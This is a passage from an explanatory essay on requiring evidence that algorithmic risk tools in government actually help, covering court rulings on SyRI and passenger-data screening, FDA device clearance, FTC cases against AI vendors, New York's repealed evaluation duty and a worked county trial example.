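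Stevenson's pattern may understate benefits, since small trials often miss modest ones. Ludwig and colleagues also argue that programmes that work in a pilot often disappoint later because ordinary agencies have less skilled and less devoted staff, whereas software runs the same way everywhere. The calculation is the same everywhere, but people's responses to it vary, and the effects faded in Kentucky and Allegheny although the software kept running.

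If bail decisions seldom change what people do, a bad risk score won't raise crime much, just as a good one won't lower it much. But many harms don't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Someone jailed for 30 days because of a score certainly loses those days, while it is uncertain whether jailing them prevents a crime. Small effects on behaviour therefore reduce a tool's likely benefit more than its likely harm.

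### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit?

Suppose using a score leads investigators to visit 200 blameless families a year and prevents 10 serious injuries to children. Many people would accept 20 frightening visits for each injury prevented. If the score prevents no injuries, even 20 visits a year would be too many.

In medicine, the patient who takes a drug's risk usually also stands to gain from it, and can refuse. In other consequential decisions, the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit. A fraud score delays payments to claimants and saves money for taxpayers. A bail score can keep a defendant in jail for weeks to protect somebody else. The agency that weighs the risk against the benefit normally bears little of the risk and may receive much of the benefit, in savings or in credit for modernising, which is a good reason for someone else to check its assessment.

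*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a video-interview tool for hiring that gave the same recording a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, thinks employers may buy such tools without caring whether they work, because the tools cut costs and provide a legal defence. Even if the scores were random and treated every group alike, candidates would still have to perform for a machine to have a chance at a job. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the savings rarely go to the people who are harmed.

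The example's most arbitrary assumption is that all harms count equally. If people judged a harm the tool causes to be twice as bad as one it prevents, a working tool would only break even, because the 25 harms it causes would count as much as the 50 it prevents. Above that ratio, a pilot would be pointless because no result could justify adopting the tool. If a caused harm counted half as much as a prevented one, a full launch would have an expected net benefit equal to preventing 7.5 harms a year, even with a 40 percent chance that the tool works.

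Narayanan cites a study by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that tried to measure how people weigh the harm of detention against the harm of crime. They asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, so detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify such people. The method is sensible because each person has to imagine both being a victim and being jailed, but the choices are hypothetical and most people have never been to jail.

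Kleinberg and colleagues replayed New York's records to compare the algorithm's choices of whom to detain with the judges', but a more important question may have been whether to detain far fewer people. Narayanan supports more calculations of this kind but warns that they can ignore who bears the harm and hide value judgements in the numbers. They also give more weight to whatever is easy to count. For example, a city can put a price on a day in jail more easily than on the privacy people lose when it links their records.

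### Suited to its aim

European courts address this question with a proportionality test. When a government measure interferes with a basic right, it must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to achieving that aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. A judge could require evidence of benefit when assessing whether the measure is suited to its aim, but two prominent rulings required very little.

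The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine official records and look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and officials applied it only in what they called problem districts. Human rights and privacy groups argued, among other things, that SyRI projects had produced nothing and so were not effective against fraud.

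The Hague District Court (2020) rejected that argument. It cited the scale of the problem, with €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also found that European case law did not require the state to establish beforehand that SyRI worked, and called the system "not an unsuitable instrument". But the amount of fraud shows only how much a good tool could save, and is no evidence that SyRI saved anything. The court's reasoning would also justify using a worse tool when the problem is bigger.

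The court ruled against SyRI, the Dutch government's welfare fraud detection system, because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance. The risk model was secret, the state did not have to tell people that it had reported them as a risk, and no independent body reviewed each project in advance. The state said it had validated the model, but the judges could not check this and counted that against the state. Evidence that the system worked therefore mattered, but only as part of transparency. An openly documented system with strong safeguards might have survived even if it had caught nobody.

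The other ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), came from the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). It concerned a directive that requires airlines to give governments their passengers' booking data. Software checks the data against databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. When staff reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people had been matched wrongly.

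The court accepted that the errors could limit the system's suitability, but not that they made it unsuitable, since it had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. It added that suitability depended on staff properly checking the matches. The error rate is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because five false alarms for each real suspect may be acceptable if an officer can dismiss a wrong match in ten minutes without contacting the passenger. The evidence of benefit was weak too. Identifying suspects is a benefit only if the police would otherwise have missed them, and the court did not ask for a comparison with what the police would have found without the system.

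Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the court never said how many false matches would be too many. They add that it ignored how false matches can outnumber correct ones when software searches a huge population for very few people. Suppose 100 of 10 million passengers are serious criminals, and the software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent passenger in a thousand. It will flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of its matches will be right. The ruling does require regular reviews of whether the criteria are still strictly necessary, and a future challenger could use these to demand evidence of benefit.

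American law approaches this question through the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes something important from a person. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed three factors: the person's interest; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

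A tool can tip this balance by changing the number of mistakes. Suppose an agency stops payments to 1,000 people a year. A hearing costs $200 and would prevent half of all mistakes, each of which costs a person $3,000. If 10 percent of the decisions are wrong, hearings for everyone cost $200,000 and prevent 50 mistakes worth $150,000. If a new tool raises the share of wrong decisions to 20 percent, the same hearings prevent mistakes worth $300,000, and the case for holding them becomes much stronger. (Judges do not do the sum this literally.)

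Error rates therefore matter more here than they did in the European rulings. But the test determines what procedure the government owes a person, and an agency can pass it with a tool that improves nothing if the tool makes no more mistakes than before. Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* criticises the court for focusing on technique and neglecting the values that due process is meant to protect. A hearing may matter to someone losing an income even if it seldom changes the result, because an official has to listen and give reasons, which error rates don't measure.

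## How could proof of benefit be required in practice?

Courts have seldom required agencies to show that a tool works, but legislators could. Legislators already require sellers or public bodies in several other fields to produce evidence of benefit. Each of those systems would treat AI tools differently.

### Drugs and medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" from clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. The evidence usually comes from large randomised trials with a main outcome chosen in advance. Most medical devices face a lower standard. Under the 510(k) process, a company only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have reached the market in the same way, so a long chain of devices can be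 sold without anyone having tested them on patients.

Nearly all medical AI takes this route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), and only six reported a randomised trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every device authorised by 5 December 2025.

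| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed article on the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and only three of the registered trials. The count probably misses some evidence, because Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on public databases and on trial links in the FDA's own summaries. But if the true number of outcome trials were ten times as high, the share would still be about 2 percent. (The researchers did not count trials of devices without AI, so AI may be no worse than other equipment.)

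A device-style rule applied to government would let a vendor sell a hotline score by showing that it resembles Allegheny County's. That would be weak evidence, because the benefit also depends on how staff use the score. A drug-style rule would require a trial, and many vendors would give up because their market is too small to recover the cost. A drug company can recover it from millions of patients, but a hotline score has a few thousand local agencies as buyers at most.

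Abulibdeh and colleagues propose an approach in between. A developer would test a device on old records before clearance, run a study of at least 500 patients in working clinics around the time of clearance, and then run a trial at several sites with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Staging the evidence is sensible, but the fixed minimums are not, because a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm can reliably detect a fall in bad outcomes from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent but could miss smaller benefits. Few of the tools in earlier sections achieved a reduction that large.

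### Ranked evidence for schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, an American school funding law, ranks evidence in four tiers. "Strong" evidence requires at least one well-run randomised experiment with a statistically significant positive effect on a relevant outcome. "Moderate" evidence requires a comparison study without random assignment, and "promising" evidence requires a correlation that accounts for differences between participating pupils and others. A research-based rationale is enough for the lowest tier if someone also studies the results. Districts must choose programmes from the top three tiers when they spend federal money set aside for improving struggling schools.

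The early-warning systems in the Midwestern trial could reach the top tier because they reduced absence and course failure. Wisconsin's red marks would not reach any of the top three tiers for graduation, since the estimated gain could be due to chance. A serious weakness of the ranking is that a programme needs only one good study and null results do not cancel it, so a product with one successful trial and five that found no effect could still rank as strong.

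### Claims in advertisements

American advertising law requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about its AI weapons scanners, which were in more than 800 schools. Evolv had said that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to a false alarm rate of 50 percent.

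Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party". The complaint alleged that Evolv helped design this test and remove unfavourable findings from the report (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The company denied wrongdoing (Government Technology, *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*) but agreed to a settlement that bars it from misrepresenting its products' performance. Some schools could cancel their contracts, but they got no money back because a 2021 Supreme Court ruling prevents the commission from using this kind of lawsuit to recover money for past deception.

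A week later the commission acted against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate available. The commission alleged that the company had no evidence for the accuracy claim, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*. In April 2025 the commission brought a similar case against Workado, whose software was supposed to detect AI-written text. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, but the commission said independent testing found 53 percent on general text.

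These cases punish false claims, so a vendor that promises only "insight" faces little legal risk. The cases also come after schools have bought the product. But a buyer can make this law more useful by requiring bidders to state in writing what their product will improve and by how much.

### Britain's guidance

The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI interventions tells officials to consider an experiment first and to turn to other methods only if one isn't feasible or appropriate. Because AI tools are digital, an agency can often control who gets one and when, which is harder with a new road or building. The guidance also argues that many AI projects deserve more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and there is more to learn.

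One of its suggestions, for agencies that have already given a tool to everyone, is to randomly choose which staff receive training or encouragement to use it. Suppose this raises use from 30 to 60 percent of cases and lowers the rate of wrong decisions by 1.5 percentage points. If the training or encouragement affects errors only by increasing use, the tool prevents about 5 errors in every 100 cases where staff used it because of the training or encouragement (1.5 ÷ 0.3).

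Evaluators should also record how staff worked before they had the tool and which model was tested, and repeat the full evaluation if the tool or its setting changes substantially. The College of Policing gives British police similar advice and calls a randomised trial the most robust way to measure a tool's impact. But all of this is advice, so an official can ignore it and still launch the tool.

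### New York's repealed duty

New York has twice enacted a legal duty to evaluate effectiveness and twice repealed it before it took effect. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024) required state agencies to evaluate whether each system could achieve its stated objectives. Agencies had to do this before first use, before any material change and at least every two years, and publish the results. The governor signed the act in December 2024, and an amendment removed the duty two months later. A bill from the New York State Senate (2025) restored the duty and extended it to counties, cities and school districts. The governor signed that bill in December 2025. The New York State Senate (2026) introduced its repeal in January 2026, and she signed the repeal in February.

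The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that the negotiations left little public record, though the sponsor's memo for the first repeal called some provisions unnecessarily burdensome. Rules that stop agencies from using AI to displace staff or take over their duties survived both rounds and now cover nearly every public employer in the state. The institute, a think tank, opposes those job protections, but the bill texts support its account of what happened to the evaluation duty.

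Even as written, the duty required an agency to stop using a tool if the assessment found biased outcomes, but not if it found that the tool failed to achieve its objectives. The agency also chose those objectives and could carry out the assessment itself.

Other proposals would require less. The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would require an independent audit before use whenever harm is plausible. The auditor would have to describe the intended benefits and the process the algorithm replaces. According to Congress Docket, companies would also have to certify that benefits outweigh harms. They would rely mainly on audits done before launch, so most certificates would be based on forecasts. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, also before the U.S. Congress, would make companies define successful performance and compare a system's performance in use with its performance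 in tests, or explain why they could not. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The official summary of the new law, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers documentation, notices, corrections and human review, but mentions no test of whether a tool helps. A 2026 California bill would have state agencies check the accuracy of a system's outputs, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1248*, but checking accuracy falls far short of checking outcomes.

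### What a rule would have to settle

Legislators would first have to decide which systems to cover. The federal test of whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision has let agencies reclassify many of their tools. New York's definition was harder to avoid because it included software that merely supports a decision. A rule could cover any tool whose output staff see while making a consequential decision, however much weight they say they give it.

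Such a broad rule would be unreasonable if it demanded a trial for everything, so the evidence should depend on what the decision can do to people. One possible scale is:

| What the tool influences | Evidence before limited use | Evidence before use in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Offers of optional help, such as tutoring | A written goal, a named baseline and an accuracy check on local records | Better results than a simple rule |
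| Checks that delay a payment | The same, plus a silent run | Better results than both random checks and staff's own choices |
| Detention, loss of income or investigation of a family | The same, plus outside approval of the trial plan | A randomised trial that follows what happens to people |

The middle column leaves room for the first trial.

Any requirement also has to settle who pays for the evaluation and who carries it out. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 medical trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 28 of the 34 measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. If vendors pay the evaluator directly, they can shape the test, as Evolv allegedly did. Small agencies will skip the evaluation if each agency has to pay for its own. It would be better for a central fund, perhaps financed by a small levy on contracts, to choose the evaluators. Britain already has part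 of this. The Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, advises departments, challenges their plans, and runs a fund that supports evaluations in priority areas.

Permission to use a tool could expire unless somebody produced evidence of its benefit. Under New York's two-year reviews, by contrast, a tool would have stayed in use unless somebody acted. New York's legislators have already written an expiry date into the surviving job protections, which end in July 2028. A useful tool could be lost because an evaluator was late, so a lapsed permission could return the tool to limited use with a comparison group instead of ending its use.

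A rule also has to define what counts as a new version. New York required a fresh assessment for any change that might alter a tool's "outcome or effect", which could include almost any update. The AI Civil Rights Act would let companies limit the first stage of a reassessment to harms that the change might cause. The FDA lets device makers agree with it in advance on which changes they will make and how they will test them. An agency could run each update on saved cases, as described earlier, and require a new trial only if the tool's advice changes in more than an agreed share of them.

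Finally, evaluators should register every trial in advance and publish every result. Suppose 20 counties each test a useless tool. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, split evenly between apparent benefit and apparent harm, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one county will find a significant benefit. If only that county publishes, other buyers will see a success. New York's law would have allowed agencies to withhold parts of an assessment for tools that detect fraud. Hiding the warning signs a fraud model uses may be reasonable, but publishing how often its flags are right does not help fraudsters.

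### Objections

Small agencies often cannot run trials on their own. The trial described earlier to detect a fall from 10 to 8 percent needs about 6,600 cases, and a hotline that handles 300 children a year would take 22 years to collect them. But a state could run one trial across 30 such hotlines, and an agency too small to join could rely on results from similar places and check that its own staff use the tool in the same way. For very rare outcomes, even a statewide trial may be too small. Agencies would then have to accept weaker evidence or do without the tool, and the choice should depend on how much harm the tool could cause.

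Models also change quickly, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. This is a strong objection to drug-style approval, in which a regulator approves one fixed product. It is a weaker objection to a standing comparison, in which a random share of cases never gets the tool, because that comparison tests each new version. It can measure short-term outcomes such as wrong decisions within months. Effects on children's safety take longer to measure, so if a vendor replaces its model every few months, the evidence on them will always be somewhat out of date.

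The cost of trials could drive out small companies. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that health-care start-ups depend on short funding cycles and that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit. If every vendor had to pay for its own trial, the largest would probably gain. Public funding would make this effect much smaller, and a good result would give an unknown company a way to compete with a famous one. A central fund could also test free alternatives such as a checklist, which no vendor has a reason to test.

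Agencies may call a system a pilot or low-impact to avoid the rule, as American agencies have done. The AI Civil Rights Act has a similar weakness, because companies would judge for themselves whether harm is plausible, though they would have to send their reasoning to the FTC. Someone outside the agency should therefore check a sample of these classifications. A pilot should qualify for lighter rules only if it has an end date, a limit on the number of cases and a comparison group, so that an agency running one would still have to produce the evidence.

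Evidence duties also delay tools that work. The Manhattan Institute similarly argues that New York's job protections make the state give up faster services and lower costs. The loss from delay can be large if a rule forbids all use until a trial ends, but it is small if an agency can launch a promising tool widely and withhold it from a random tenth of cases, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

### One county, from tender to renewal

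Suppose a county's hotline receives reports about 2,200 children a year, and officials want to buy a risk score. About 10 percent of the children have a hospital visit for an injury within the following year. In the tender, the county describes how its workers decide now and asks each bidder to state how much its score would lower that rate. Bidders must also keep the same version throughout the trial and let the county publish the results. The contract ends after three years unless the county renews it.

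The state pays a university team to evaluate the bids. The team runs each model, and a one-page checklist, on five years of old records. Suppose the best model's highest-scoring tenth includes 45 percent of the children who later entered foster care, and the checklist's includes 30 percent. That difference is a good reason to test the model. If the checklist had done nearly as well, the county could have saved money by testing it instead.

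The county starts with a three-month silent run. The team finds that the software treats families who recently moved to the county as if they had no history, and the vendor corrects the error.

On its own, the county would need three years to enrol the 6,600 children for the trial. Two neighbouring counties of the same size join, which cuts this to one year. A computer picks half the households by lottery, and workers see scores only for those. The team then follows every child for a year through the state's hospital records. Meanwhile, the counties keep the lottery going for new reports.

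Before the trial, the counties publish how they will decide whether to keep the score. They will use it for every family if the results rule out the possibility that it has no benefit, as long as investigations of blameless families have not risen by more than an agreed number. They will drop it if the results rule out a fall of at least 1 percentage point, the smallest fall they consider worth the price. If neither happens, they will renew for one year and continue the lottery.

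The results arrive thirty months after the counties sign the contract. Of the 3,300 children in each group, 330 had an injury visit in the group without the score and 307 in the group with it, a fall of 0.7 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.7, so the counties renew the contract for a year and keep the lottery. Results for the second year's children will double the data and narrow the range to about 1 point on either side of the estimate. If the results are still inconclusive, the three counties will have to weigh their best estimate against the cost and explain their choice publicly.

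At renewal the vendor offers a newer model. The team runs it on the saved cases and finds that it changes the "high-risk" label for 3 percent of children. The counties had set a limit of 5 percent, so they accept the update without a new trial. The team posts the first result in a public register, with the version number and a screenshot of what workers saw, so that a fourth county can find it before buying the same score.
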